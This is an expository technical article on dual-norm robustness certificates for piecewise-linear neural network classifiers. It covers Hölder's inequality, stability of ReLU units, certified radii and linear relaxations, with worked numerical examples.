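# Dual-norm certificates of stable decisions in piecewise-linear networks

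## What a robustness certificate claims

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier's decision on a particular input stays the same under any change to that input within stated limits. The classifiers here are neural networks, programs with many numerical parameters that training has adjusted to sort images or other data into classes. These networks can be accurate on ordinary data and still change their answer after an alteration too small for a person to notice. Researchers call an input altered to produce a wrong answer an adversarial example. Testing alone cannot rule out adversarial examples because an image can be altered slightly in infinitely many ways, whereas a certificate covers every alteration within its limits.

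Dual-norm certificates are among the simplest robustness certificates. They apply to networks that are linear on each of many regions of their input space, and they rely on the fact that the worst value of a linear function over a ball has a closed formula.

### Networks made of linear pieces

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, turns a number y into max(0, y). A ReLU network alternates between affine maps, which take weighted sums of their inputs and add constants, and ReLUs applied to each resulting number. A final affine map produces the output. For a given input to the network, a unit is on if the number it receives is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern records which units are on.

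Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) work through a small network in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. It has two inputs, s and t, and two layers of three units. The sums in the first layer are s, t and −t. If a, b and c are the outputs of that layer, the sums in the second are −a + b − c, b and c. The network's output is the first unit of the second layer minus the second plus the third. At s = 1 and t = 2, both layers give 1, 2 and 0, and the output is −1. In each layer, the first two units are on and the third is off. The same pattern holds at every input with s > 0 and t > s, where the output simplifies to (t − s) − t = −s. At s = 2 and t = 1, the first unit of the second layer is off, and the output becomes −t.

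A linear region is a set of inputs that share one activation pattern. The network is a single affine function on each region. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that each region is a polyhedron, a convex set with flat faces. A network with six units can have at most 2⁶ = 64 patterns, and the one above has seven.

Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature. Their small network has seven regions if each activation pattern counts as one, but only three if regions are the largest pieces on which the output is affine. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) describes one way the counts can differ, in which the ReLUs zero out a whole layer and many patterns give the same function. The pattern definition is the convenient one for certificates because a program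 can check it unit by unit.

A classifier gives each class a score and chooses the class with the highest score. The margin against a rival class is the chosen class's score minus the rival's. A classifier of handwritten digits has ten classes and therefore nine margins for each image, and its decision holds as long as all nine are positive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) states that the decision cannot change if the lowest value of each margin, over all permitted changes to the input, is positive. Most of the difficulty lies in finding these lowest values, or safe underestimates of them.

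### What a norm ball permits

Write the change as a vector δ added to the input x. A norm measures the size of δ, and the permitted perturbations are those whose size is at most some radius ε. Together they form a norm ball. Three norms account for most of the work on certificates:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Its ball lets every pixel of an image move by up to ε, all at the same time.
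- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. A large change to one pixel uses up budget that the others then cannot spend.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Its ball suits disturbances that fall on a few coordinates.

At equal ε the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball, which lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, so a certificate for the ℓ∞ ball covers the other two. But the same ε allows very different changes in different norms. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) shows a handwritten 7 of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with intensities from 0 to 1, beside a brighter copy and a copy with a stray dot. If the brighter copy adds 0.05 to each pixel, the change has size 0.05 in ℓ∞, 1.4 in ℓ2 and 39.2 in ℓ1. If the dot turns four pixels from 0 to 1, the change has size 1 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 4 in ℓ1. Of these two copies, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around the original image contains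 only the brighter one, and the ℓ1 ball of radius 4 contains only the one with the dot.

The disturbance can also enter at the output of an intermediate layer. The layers after it then form a smaller network of the same kind, with the disturbed layer's output in the role of x. The proofs depend on the final perturbation, after which the remaining layers run undisturbed.

### The dual norm and Hölder's inequality

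Suppose that a margin changes by c·δ = c₁δ₁ + c₂δ₂ + … when the input changes by δ, where c is a fixed vector of coefficients. The dual norm of c is the largest value of c·δ when δ has size at most 1. Since c·δ is linear in δ, the largest possible increase in the margin when δ has size at most ε is ε times the dual norm. The largest possible decrease is the same, because δ and −δ have the same size.

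Hölder's inequality identifies the dual norm. The ℓp norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of its absolute coordinates; ℓ∞ is its limit for large p. If 1/p + 1/q = 1, then |c·δ| is at most the ℓq norm of c times the ℓp norm of δ. To prove this for 1 < p < ∞, we rescale both vectors so that these norms equal 1. We then apply Young's inequality, uv ≤ uᵖ/p + v^q/q for non-negative u and v, to each product |δᵢ||cᵢ|. Summing over the coordinates gives |c·δ| ≤ 1/p + 1/q = 1, and undoing the rescaling gives the original bound.

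When p = ∞, the bound follows without rescaling. Each |δᵢ| is at most ε, so |c·δ| ≤ ε(|c₁| + |c₂| + …), which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of c.

The bound is attained, which is why one can speak of the worst case and not merely of a limit on it. In the ℓ∞ ball the maximising perturbation moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of the sign of its coefficient. In the ℓ2 ball it points along c, and in the ℓ1 ball it spends the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest coefficient. For coefficients c = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1 the numbers are these:

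| Ball for δ | Dual norm of c | Maximising δ | Largest c·δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1: 3 + 4 = 7 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2: √(9 + 16) = 5 | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞: 4 | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 |

The choice of norm matters little with two coordinates but can change the answer completely with 784. If every coefficient is 0.01, the worst-case change in the output at ε = 0.1 is 0.784 under ℓ∞ and 0.028 under ℓ2. Each pixel has little effect on its own, but the ℓ∞ ball allows all of them to change by ε at once, and their effects can add up. Lecture notes from MIT present the ℓ∞ calculation for a linear regression model and draw the general conclusion that an input with many coordinates can magnify a small perturbation.

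For a classifier that is linear everywhere, this already gives a complete certificate. The decision is stable if the margin exceeds ε times the dual norm of the coefficients. Dividing the margin by the dual norm gives the certified radius, the largest perturbation size the proof covers. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves the two-class case in separate theorems for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls, each with a proof of a line or two.

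For the same coefficients (3, −4) and a margin of 0.6 at the undisturbed input, the certified radius is 0.6/5 = 0.12 in ℓ2 and 0.6/7 ≈ 0.086 in ℓ∞. At ε = 0.1, the decision is therefore safe in the ℓ2 ball but not in the ℓ∞ ball, where the perturbation (−0.1, 0.1) lowers the margin by 0.7 to −0.1.

### Proof, failed search and probability

People who call a network "robust" at some ε may have any of three claims in mind:

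- No permitted perturbation changes the decision.
- A search for a permitted perturbation that changes the decision found none.
- If the perturbation is random, with a stated distribution, it changes the decision with probability at most p.

Here, only a claim about every permitted perturbation counts as a certificate. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) describes the aim as a radius around each test point within which "no attack whatsoever" can produce an adversarial example.

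An attack is a directed search for a permitted perturbation that changes the decision. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the network's loss, the quantity minimised in training, and moves every input coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. This is the maximising perturbation for the ℓ∞ ball, with the gradient in place of c. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of the same kind and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. A successful attack proves that the decision is not stable, since anyone can run the network on the perturbed input and confirm the change. Stability remains unproven when an attack fails, and Zhao's explanations for failure include an attack that is too weak, a badly conditioned search and gradients that the network's design masks.

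The attack and the certificate use the same formula but apply it to different objects. One step of the attack finds the worst-case perturbation of a linear function because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a ReLU network, the gradient describes only the region around the current input, and the worst perturbation may lie in another region.

The probabilistic claim is also weaker than a certificate, because it allows a small share of the permitted perturbations to change the decision. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020), for instance, looks for the largest ℓ∞ ball on which a uniformly random input is misclassified with no more than a chosen probability. In the two-coordinate example, at ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞, the perturbations that overturn the decision fill a small triangle in one corner of the square of permitted perturbations, about one ninety-sixth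 of its area. It is therefore true that at most 2 per cent of uniformly random perturbations change the decision, but a certificate that no permitted perturbation changes it would be false. Fifty random trials would all miss the triangle about 59 per cent of the time, whereas the sign attack reaches it on the first step.

### Sound and complete methods

A certification method is sound if it never certifies an unstable decision. It is complete if, given enough time, it also settles every case, either by proving the decision stable or by finding a perturbation that changes it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Completeness can require far more computation, because a method may have to examine a great many activation patterns, and the number of possible patterns doubles with each added unit. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification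 with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) notes that finding the smallest perturbation that changes a ReLU network's decision is an NP-complete problem. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm can solve all such problems in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

Many practical methods therefore give up completeness but keep soundness. They replace the set of outputs that the network can produce with a larger set that is easier to handle, and check that every margin is positive on the larger set. The method in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) is guaranteed to detect all adversarial examples, but it may also flag harmless inputs, so a failure to certify a decision does not show that the decision is unstable.

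The true robust radius of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. A sound method gives a lower bound on this radius, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. In the two-coordinate example, the true ℓ∞ radius is about 0.086, so a method that reports 0.05 is sound but loose, and one that reports 0.09 is wrong. Not every published robustness score is a lower bound. Zhang and colleagues point to CLEVER, which estimates the radius with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. CLEVER scales to large networks and reflects their relative robustness, but its estimate is not guaranteed to lie below the true radius.

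### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate proves that the network's decision is stable around one input. Certificates for a thousand test images prove nothing about another image, which needs its own calculation.

Stability also does not imply that the decision is correct. Zhao defines a certificate by comparing the decision on the perturbed input with the decision on the original input, but defines an adversarial example by comparing it with the true label. If a network classifies a 7 as a 1 by a wide margin, a valid certificate can show that it will still classify it as a 1 throughout the ball. To conclude that the decisions in the ball are correct, one must also know the true label and assume that no permitted perturbation turns the digit into a different one.

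The ball is a modelling choice. Zhao calls it a threat model, which makes explicit what an adversary can do but does not fully capture what people perceive as similar. Albarghouthi notes that one might want an image classifier to be robust to changes in contrast, rotation, photographic filters and white balance, among other things, and that nobody can specify every such property. Shifting a digit sideways by a few pixels hardly changes how it looks to a reader, but it can turn white pixels black along the digit's edges, which puts the shifted image far outside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1. Albarghouthi is among the researchers who think specification is harder than verification. A correct proof may cover disturbances that have little to do with the ones a deployed system encounters.

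## Proof when no unit switches

For a classifier that is linear everywhere, the certified radius is the margin divided by the dual norm of its coefficients. The same formula works for a ReLU network if the ball of permitted perturbations lies inside one linear region. The proof therefore first shows that no unit changes state anywhere in the ball, then bounds the margin of the single affine function the network computes there.

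### Carrying the perturbation forward as a variable

Suppose the final perturbation δ enters at a layer whose output before δ is h. If δ is a change to the input, h is the input itself. The program runs the network on ordinary numbers up to this layer, so h already includes the effect of any earlier perturbation, which needs no further treatment.

From there on, the program keeps δ as a variable. The next affine map, with weight matrix W and constants b, turns h + δ into (Wh + b) + Wδ. The number that a unit receives, its pre-activation, is therefore z + a·δ, where z is the undisturbed value and a is the unit's row of W.

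Write ‖a‖∗ for the dual norm of a. When δ has size at most ε, a·δ lies between −ε‖a‖∗ and ε‖a‖∗. The unit is therefore stable if

|z| > ε‖a‖∗.

A stable unit outputs z + a·δ if it is on and 0 if it is off. In both cases the output is still a number plus a linear term in δ. The next affine map takes weighted sums of these outputs, and the sums have the same form, so the program can repeat the test on the next layer of units. It must test the layers in order, because the coefficients at one layer are correct throughout the ball only if every unit between the perturbation and that layer has passed the test.

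If all units pass, the margin against each rival class is m + g·δ throughout the ball, where m is the undisturbed margin. Its lowest value over the ball is m − ε‖g‖∗, and the decision is stable if this is positive for every rival. The bound is exact because some permitted δ attains it. If the bound is negative for some rival, the program can compute a perturbation that changes the decision, so the method is complete whenever no unit can switch.

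*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) counts a unit with a pre-activation of exactly zero as both on and off. This is safe because the unit's output is the same in both cases: z + a·δ equals 0 at that point. For the same reason, the test can also accept |z| = ε‖a‖∗.

The main drawback is that each unit needs a vector with one coefficient per coordinate of δ. In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein test a ten-layer network with 1,024 hidden units in total, which needs about 800,000 coefficients for a 784-pixel image. They note that a single forward pass is enough to compute the coefficients.

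### A worked example

Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and two hidden units with pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The class scores are ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂), so the margin of the first class over the second is ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). At the input (2, 1), the network chooses the first class with a margin of 3 − 1 = 2. Let δ be an input change with ℓ∞ norm at most 0.5. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm.

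| Quantity | Undisturbed value | Coefficients of δ | ℓ1 norm | Range at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 3 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| z₂ | 1 | (1, −1) | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Margin | 2 | (0, 2) | 2 | 1 to 3 |

Both units stay on throughout the ball, although z₂ reaches zero at δ = (−0.5, 0.5) without going negative. The margin is therefore z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂ everywhere in the ball, with gradient (0, 2). Its lowest value is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, which proves that the decision is stable.

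Interval arithmetic needs less computation because it keeps only the range of each unit and discards the coefficients. It finds the same ranges for z₁ and z₂ as before, then bounds the margin by subtracting the highest z₂ from the lowest z₁. This gives 2 − 2 = 0, which does not prove that the decision is stable. The bound is too low because no single perturbation produces both extremes: z₁ falls to 2 only if both inputs drop by 0.5, whereas z₂ rises to 2 only if x₁ rises by 0.5 and x₂ drops by 0.5.

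This loss of information is called the dependency problem. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, illustrate it with a toy network that steers an aircraft. The distance x to an intruder lies between 4 and 6, and the approach angle y lies between 1 and 5. The hidden units compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the steering angle is the first minus the second. Interval arithmetic puts the angle between 0 and 22, so it cannot prove that the angle stays below 20. Both hidden units are always on, so the symbolic calculation can simplify the output to x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) adds that chained computations amplify the problem, so deep networks are particularly prone to it.

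For networks without ReLUs, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) attributes the difference to when each method takes absolute values. The symbolic calculation multiplies the weight matrices first, so contributions of opposite sign can cancel. Interval arithmetic takes the absolute value of every matrix entry before multiplying. The same comparison applies to the worked example as long as both units are on, because the ReLUs then pass their inputs through unchanged. The product of the matrices is (0, 2), whose absolute values sum to 2. If the absolute values are taken first, the product is (2, 2), which sums to 4. With ε = 0.5, the symbolic calculation therefore subtracts 1 from the margin of 2, and interval arithmetic subtracts 2.

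The symbolic method gives a better bound here but barely increases the certified radius. The interval bound on the margin is 2 − 4ε, which is positive for every ε below 0.5. The symbolic proof holds only up to ε = 0.5 because z₂ may switch off beyond that point.

### Bounding the difference of two scores

The same cancellation is why the proof bounds the margin directly rather than each score separately. Separate bounds also give a valid certificate. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof language Lean, proves that the decision holds if the lower bound on the chosen class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other score. But this condition lets the two scores being compared take their worst values at different perturbations.

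Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, express the loss from bounding two scores separately as the inequality ‖g₁ − g₂‖∗ ≤ ‖g₁‖∗ + ‖g₂‖∗, where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the scores. In the worked example, the gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the left side is 2 and the right side is 4. Separate bounds therefore again reduce the certified margin at ε = 0.5 from 1 to 0.

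The loss is greater when a perturbation moves both scores together. Suppose the scores are 5x + 1 and 5x. Their difference is always 1, so no change to x can alter the decision. But at x = 0 and ε = 0.2, the first score ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from −1 to 1. These ranges overlap, so a method that uses only the ranges cannot certify the decision.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) uses interval arithmetic in the earlier layers but merges the subtraction of the two scores with the last affine map. Bounding the output of the one combined row of weights gives a tighter result than bounding each score separately.

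*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) follows the same two-part plan for attention, an operation that combines parts of the input according to computed scores. The proof first shows that the largest attention score in each row stays the largest throughout the ball, then compares the possible change in the class scores with the margin. The proof bounds each class score separately, so the margin must exceed twice the largest change in a single score, since one score may fall while the other rises.

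### Two distances and the certified radius

So far ε has been given in advance. The stability test also shows how large ε can be. A unit passes as long as ε is below |z|/‖a‖∗, so all units pass as long as ε is below the smallest of these ratios. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein build their theorem on this ratio and the corresponding one for the margin:

- d_B is the smallest value of |z|/‖a‖∗ over all hidden units.
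- d_D is the smallest value of m/‖g‖∗ over all rival classes.

Both d_B and d_D use the coefficients that hold in the input's linear region. The first, d_B, is the distance from the input to the boundary of that region. The second, d_D, is the distance from the input to the decision boundary that the classifier would have if the region's affine function held everywhere.

By the theorem, the smaller of d_B and d_D is a safe radius, meaning that no smaller perturbation changes the decision. If d_D is at most d_B, then d_D is the exact robust radius.

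To bring z + a·δ to zero, a perturbation δ must satisfy a·δ = −z. By Hölder's inequality, |a·δ| is at most ‖a‖∗ times the size of δ, so δ must have size at least |z|/‖a‖∗. Some δ attains this bound because Hölder's inequality is tight, so |z|/‖a‖∗ is the distance to the hyperplane z + a·δ = 0. Hence no unit can change sign inside the ball of radius d_B.

Suppose first that d_B is smaller than d_D. Throughout the ball of radius d_B, the margin over each rival equals m + g·δ, which is at least m − d_B‖g‖∗. This bound is positive because d_B is below m/‖g‖∗ for every rival. The decision therefore holds throughout the ball, and the true robust radius exceeds d_B by an unknown amount.

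Now suppose that d_D is at most d_B. By the same formula, every margin stays positive for perturbations smaller than d_D. At size d_D, some perturbation attains Hölder's bound for the nearest rival and brings the margin over that rival to zero. The perturbed input lies inside the region or on its edge, where the affine formula still equals the network's output, so d_D is the smallest perturbation size that produces a tie.

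In the worked example, the ratios for the two units are 3/2 = 1.5 and 1/2 = 0.5, so d_B = 0.5. The margin gives d_D = 2/2 = 1. The theorem therefore guarantees a radius of 0.5. The true radius is 1. The perturbation (0, −1) gives the input (2, 0), where both scores are 2, and no smaller perturbation produces a tie.

Croce and colleagues also describe how to improve the guarantee by checking neighbouring regions. The program crosses the nearest face of the region, computes the affine function on the other side and searches for a closer decision boundary there. In the example, the nearest face is z₂ = 0. Beyond it the second unit is off, and the margin is z₁, which stays positive up to a distance of 1.5. The ball of radius 1.5 meets no third region in its interior, so checking this one neighbour proves that the distance of 1 found in the original region is exact. In larger networks many faces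 may lie close together, and their implementation checks at most five neighbouring regions.

The formulas for d_B and d_D allow δ to point in any direction. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, part of the ball contains impossible images. A certificate for the whole ball is still valid, but its radius may be smaller than necessary. With the pixel limits included, the distance to a hyperplane has no closed formula, but solving a convex problem in one variable gives it. Including the limits raised Croce and colleagues' lower bounds by 20 per cent on average.

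### Earlier and parallel results

Two years before the published version of this theorem, Hein and Andriushchenko gave what they described as the first formal guarantees for individual inputs. Their theorem applies to classifiers whose scores have continuous derivatives. For each rival, the margin at the input is divided by the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient within a ball of radius R around the input. The safe radius is the smallest of these quotients over all rivals, or R if that is smaller. R can then be chosen to make the safe radius as large as possible. The proof adds up the change in the margin along the straight line from x to x + δ and applies Hölder's inequality at each point.

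The gradient is constant inside a linear region, so if R equals d_B, Hein and Andriushchenko's expression reduces to the smaller of d_B and d_D, the radius in the later theorem. Their bound is exact for linear classifiers. For neural networks, they worked it out in the ℓ2 norm, with one hidden layer and a smooth approximation to ReLU. They remark that the amount of computation grows rapidly with more layers, because it has to consider almost every path through the network separately.

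Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, derived the ℓ2 form of d_B at about the same time as Croce and colleagues, but for a different purpose, which was to keep the network's gradient stable. Many methods explain a prediction by the gradient at the input, and such an explanation is unreliable if a tiny step changes the gradient. The gradient is constant throughout any ball inside one linear region. Lee and colleagues point out that a stable gradient can still be large, so the decision may change inside the region. A certificate for the decision therefore also needs d_D.

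Lee and colleagues use binary search to find the largest ℓ1 ball that fits in the region, checking at each step whether all the ball's corners lie inside. With D input coordinates, an ℓ1 ball has 2D corners, but an ℓ∞ ball has 2ᴰ, which is too many to check for an image. The dual-norm formula replaces this search with one division per unit and works for both balls.

### Why the gradient alone is not enough

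The quantity d_D alone does not certify that a decision is stable. For example, a network with one input can have the margin 1 − 10 ReLU(x − 0.2). At x = 0 the unit is off, the margin is 1 and the gradient is zero, so dividing the margin by the dual norm of the gradient would suggest an unlimited radius. But the unit switches on at x = 0.2, and the margin then falls steeply to zero at x = 0.3, beyond which the decision flips.

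The stability test prevents the error. The unit has z = −0.2 and coefficient 1, so d_B = 0.2. The certificate therefore covers changes up to 0.2, which is correct but smaller than the true radius of 0.3.

The gradient formula is still useful as an approximation. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, estimate the damage from an attack as ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. They note that the estimate becomes exact only for infinitesimally small perturbations and that higher-order terms may dominate for finite ones. Their experiments suggest that the first-order term usually dominates in practice. This supports using gradients to study average vulnerability, but a certificate has to hold for the particular input.

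Sampling the gradient at many points does not solve the problem either. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) constructs a counterexample to the CLEVER score, which estimates the robust radius from sampled gradients. He rounds the input with a staircase function before passing it to a highly sensitive classifier. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so the classifier appears constant at randomly sampled points. A variant makes the function continuous by replacing each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. As the ramps become narrower, the chance that a finite sample lands on one of them tends to zero.

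A ReLU network can contain such ramps, because the difference of two ReLUs is a ramp. The certificate based on d_B remains valid for these networks. Each ramp begins and ends where a unit switches, so with 255 steps per unit interval, d_B is at most half a step (1/510). The method then reports a very small radius, whereas CLEVER would report a large one.

The largest gradient over all possible inputs also gives a valid certificate, without a stability test. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) surveys ten years of work on classifiers designed so that this global bound is known. In the example above, the steepest slope is 10, so the global bound certifies a radius of 1/10 = 0.1, half the radius from the stability test. Hein and Andriushchenko explain that global bounds can be loose because an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large areas and changes sharply between them. The sharp changes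 determine the global bound even for inputs far from them. In their experiments, local gradient bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

### The assumptions

The certificate does not depend on how the network learned its weights or on how an attacker searches for a perturbation. It does rest on five conditions:

- The program knows the weights of the network that will make the decision. A proof about one set of weights need not hold for another. If the weight on ReLU(z₂) in the worked example were 1.2 instead of 1, the lowest margin at ε = 0.5 would be 0.6, and a certificate that gave it as 1 would be wrong.
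- The perturbation has size at most ε in the stated norm. Without a limit on its size, g·δ has no lower bound unless g is zero. The norm matters too, since a certificate for an ℓ2 ball does not cover the larger ℓ∞ ball of the same radius.
- One class has a strictly higher score than all others. In a tie, the smallest margin is zero and so is the certified radius. Which class the program reports then depends on its rule for breaking ties.
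- Every unit after the perturbation is stable. If a unit can switch, the coefficients beyond it may be wrong for part of the ball, as in the example with the hidden slope of 10. Linear relaxations deal with such units by enclosing each one between two linear functions.
- The arithmetic is exact. If the true lower bound is slightly negative, rounding can make it appear positive. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) avoids this by deriving its bounds in exact fractions.

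Of these conditions, stability limits the method most. Since d_B is a minimum over all hidden units, a single unit close to zero can make the certified radius tiny, however large the margin is. Lee and colleagues note that the distance is zero when the input lies on the boundary between regions. Croce and colleagues found that the linear regions of normally trained networks are too small for meaningful guarantees, so they trained networks to have larger ones.

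The condition is also stricter than necessary to keep the decision stable. In the worked example, z₂ can switch off just beyond a radius of 0.5, but the decision stays the same up to a radius of 1. Crossing into a region with the same affine function does not affect the margin.

### A perturbation after the last ReLU

Only units after the perturbation need to pass the stability test. If δ enters just before the last layer of ReLUs, the program checks only that layer. If δ enters after the last ReLU, the program has no units to check.

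In that case only affine maps follow, so the margin is m + g·δ for every δ, and d_D is the true robust radius. If a single affine map remains, g is the difference between the rows of its weight matrix for the chosen class and the rival.

Suppose the disturbance in the worked example is added to the hidden units' outputs, 3 and 1. The margin becomes (3 + δ₁) − (1 + δ₂). The coefficients of δ are (1, −1), with ℓ1 norm 2, so the exact ℓ∞ radius is 2/2 = 1. The perturbation (−1, 1) makes both outputs 2, producing a tie.

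The same reasoning applies to input changes when the whole classifier is affine. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* considers an image that passes through a linear projection W and then a linear classifier with a weight vector for each class. If u is the chosen class's vector and v is a rival's, the margin between them has coefficients Wᵀ(u − v). The paper extends its two-class theorems to several classes by testing the margin against each rival. When a non-linear network follows the projection, the paper gives only a bound on its overall sensitivity.

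A radius at a hidden layer applies to changes in that layer's output and must be converted before it applies to the input. In the worked example, an input change of ℓ∞ size ε can move each hidden output by as much as 2ε. The radius of 1 at the hidden layer therefore guarantees a stable decision only for input changes of ℓ∞ size less than 0.5.

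## Proof when some units may switch

The example network with inputs x₁ and x₂ fails the stability test at ε = 0.75. Its second unit receives z₂ = 1 + δ₁ − δ₂, which ranges from −0.5 to 2.5 over the ℓ∞ ball, so some perturbations in the ball switch it off, and no single affine function gives the margin throughout the ball. The decision is still stable for every perturbation smaller than 1.

A linear relaxation can prove some cases that the stability test misses. It bounds each unstable unit's output between two linear functions of the unit's input. The bound on the margin then remains linear in δ, so the dual norm still gives the bound's minimum, but this may be lower than the margin's true minimum.

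### Two lines around an unstable unit

Suppose that a unit's pre-activation z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. For any α between 0 and 1,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u) on the graph of the ReLU. The ReLU is convex, so its graph lies on or below this line between the two points. The lower line, αz, never rises above the graph. If z is at least 0, then αz ≤ z because α is at most 1. If z is negative, then αz ≤ 0 because α is at least 0.

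For the second unit of the example, l = −0.5 and u = 2.5, so the upper line is (5/6)(z₂ + 0.5). The line is farthest above the ReLU at z₂ = 0, where the gap is u|l|/(u − l) = 5/12. This gap approaches 0 as l does, so a unit whose input can fall only slightly below 0 adds little error. A stable unit adds none, because the program uses its exact output, z or 0, in place of both lines.

No straight line above the ReLU can improve on the upper one, since it would have to pass through or above the same two end points. Below the ReLU, the tightest convex enclosure needs two lines, 0 and z. These form a triangle with the upper line, and Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, describes this triangle relaxation as the best convex enclosure of a single ReLU over a given range. A program that uses both lower lines has to solve an optimisation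 problem, but one that keeps only one line below and one above can compute the bound by substitution.

### Why the sign of the later coefficient decides

Let r₁, …, rₙ be the outputs of a layer, and suppose that we need a lower bound on the weighted sum c₁r₁ + … + cₙrₙ. We replace each output rⱼ with a line in its pre-activation zⱼ:

- If cⱼ is positive or zero, we use the lower line. From rⱼ ≥ αⱼzⱼ it follows that cⱼrⱼ ≥ cⱼαⱼzⱼ.
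- If cⱼ is negative, we use the upper line. Multiplying rⱼ ≤ uⱼ(zⱼ − lⱼ)/(uⱼ − lⱼ) by a negative number reverses the inequality, so the right-hand side times cⱼ is a lower bound on cⱼrⱼ.

Adding these inequalities gives a linear function of the pre-activations that never exceeds the original sum. This holds at each permitted δ, for the values the pre-activations take there. We can therefore write the pre-activations in terms of the preceding layer's outputs and apply the same rule again, without taking a worst case between layers. By induction over the layers, this gives a linear function of δ that never exceeds the margin in the ball.

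Using the wrong line can produce a false certificate. In the example, the margin ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) has a coefficient of −1 on the second unit. If a program used the lower line with α = 0 for that unit, it would drop the unit and report a minimum margin of 1.5 at ε = 0.75, when the true minimum is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues prove the sign rule for any activation function that two lines can enclose, including smooth ones such as the hyperbolic tangent. Their method, CROWN, applies the rule backwards from the output.

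### The backward calculation

1. The program finds a range [l, u] for every hidden unit after the point where δ enters.
2. It writes the margin against one rival as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. The weights are the chosen class's row of the final weight matrix minus the rival's row.
3. It replaces each output with z if the unit is always on, with 0 if the unit is always off, and otherwise with the line that the sign of the output's weight selects.
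4. It writes each pre-activation as a weighted sum of the preceding layer's outputs plus a constant, and collects the terms.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until only δ remains. The bound now has the form k + g·δ.
6. It takes the worst case over the ball, k − ε‖g‖∗. This step is the concretisation, and it happens once for each bound.

The decision is stable if the result is positive for every rival. If every unit is stable, the calculation gives the same exact margin as carrying δ forward. It runs backwards because the line chosen at each unit depends on that unit's coefficient, which the later layers determine.

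At ε = 0.75, the first unit of the example ranges from 1.5 to 4.5 and is always on, so its output is z₁. The second unit has a negative coefficient and takes the upper line. The margin is therefore at least

z₁ − (5/6)(z₂ + 0.5) = 1.75 + (1/6)δ₁ + (11/6)δ₂,

because z₁ = 3 + δ₁ + δ₂ and z₂ = 1 + δ₁ − δ₂. The coefficients of δ have ℓ1 norm 2, so the lowest value is 1.75 − 0.75 × 2 = 0.25. This proves that the decision is stable. Interval arithmetic subtracts the highest second output from the lowest first output and gets 1.5 − 2.5 = −1, which proves nothing.

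The true minimum is 0.5. When the second unit is on, the margin is 2x₂, and x₂ is at least 0.25, so the margin is at least 0.5. When it is off, x₂ is at least x₁, which is at least 1.25, so the margin x₁ + x₂ is at least 2.5.

The perturbation (−0.75, −0.75) minimises both the true margin and the linear bound. At this point z₂ = 1, so the second unit outputs 1, but the upper line gives 1.25. This excess of 0.25 accounts for the whole difference between the true margin of 0.5 and the bound of 0.25.

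For any ε from 0.5 to 1.5, the same calculation gives a bound of 2.5 − 3ε. The relaxation therefore certifies every ε below 5/6, compared with 0.5 for the stability test and a true radius of 1.

### How the program finds the ranges

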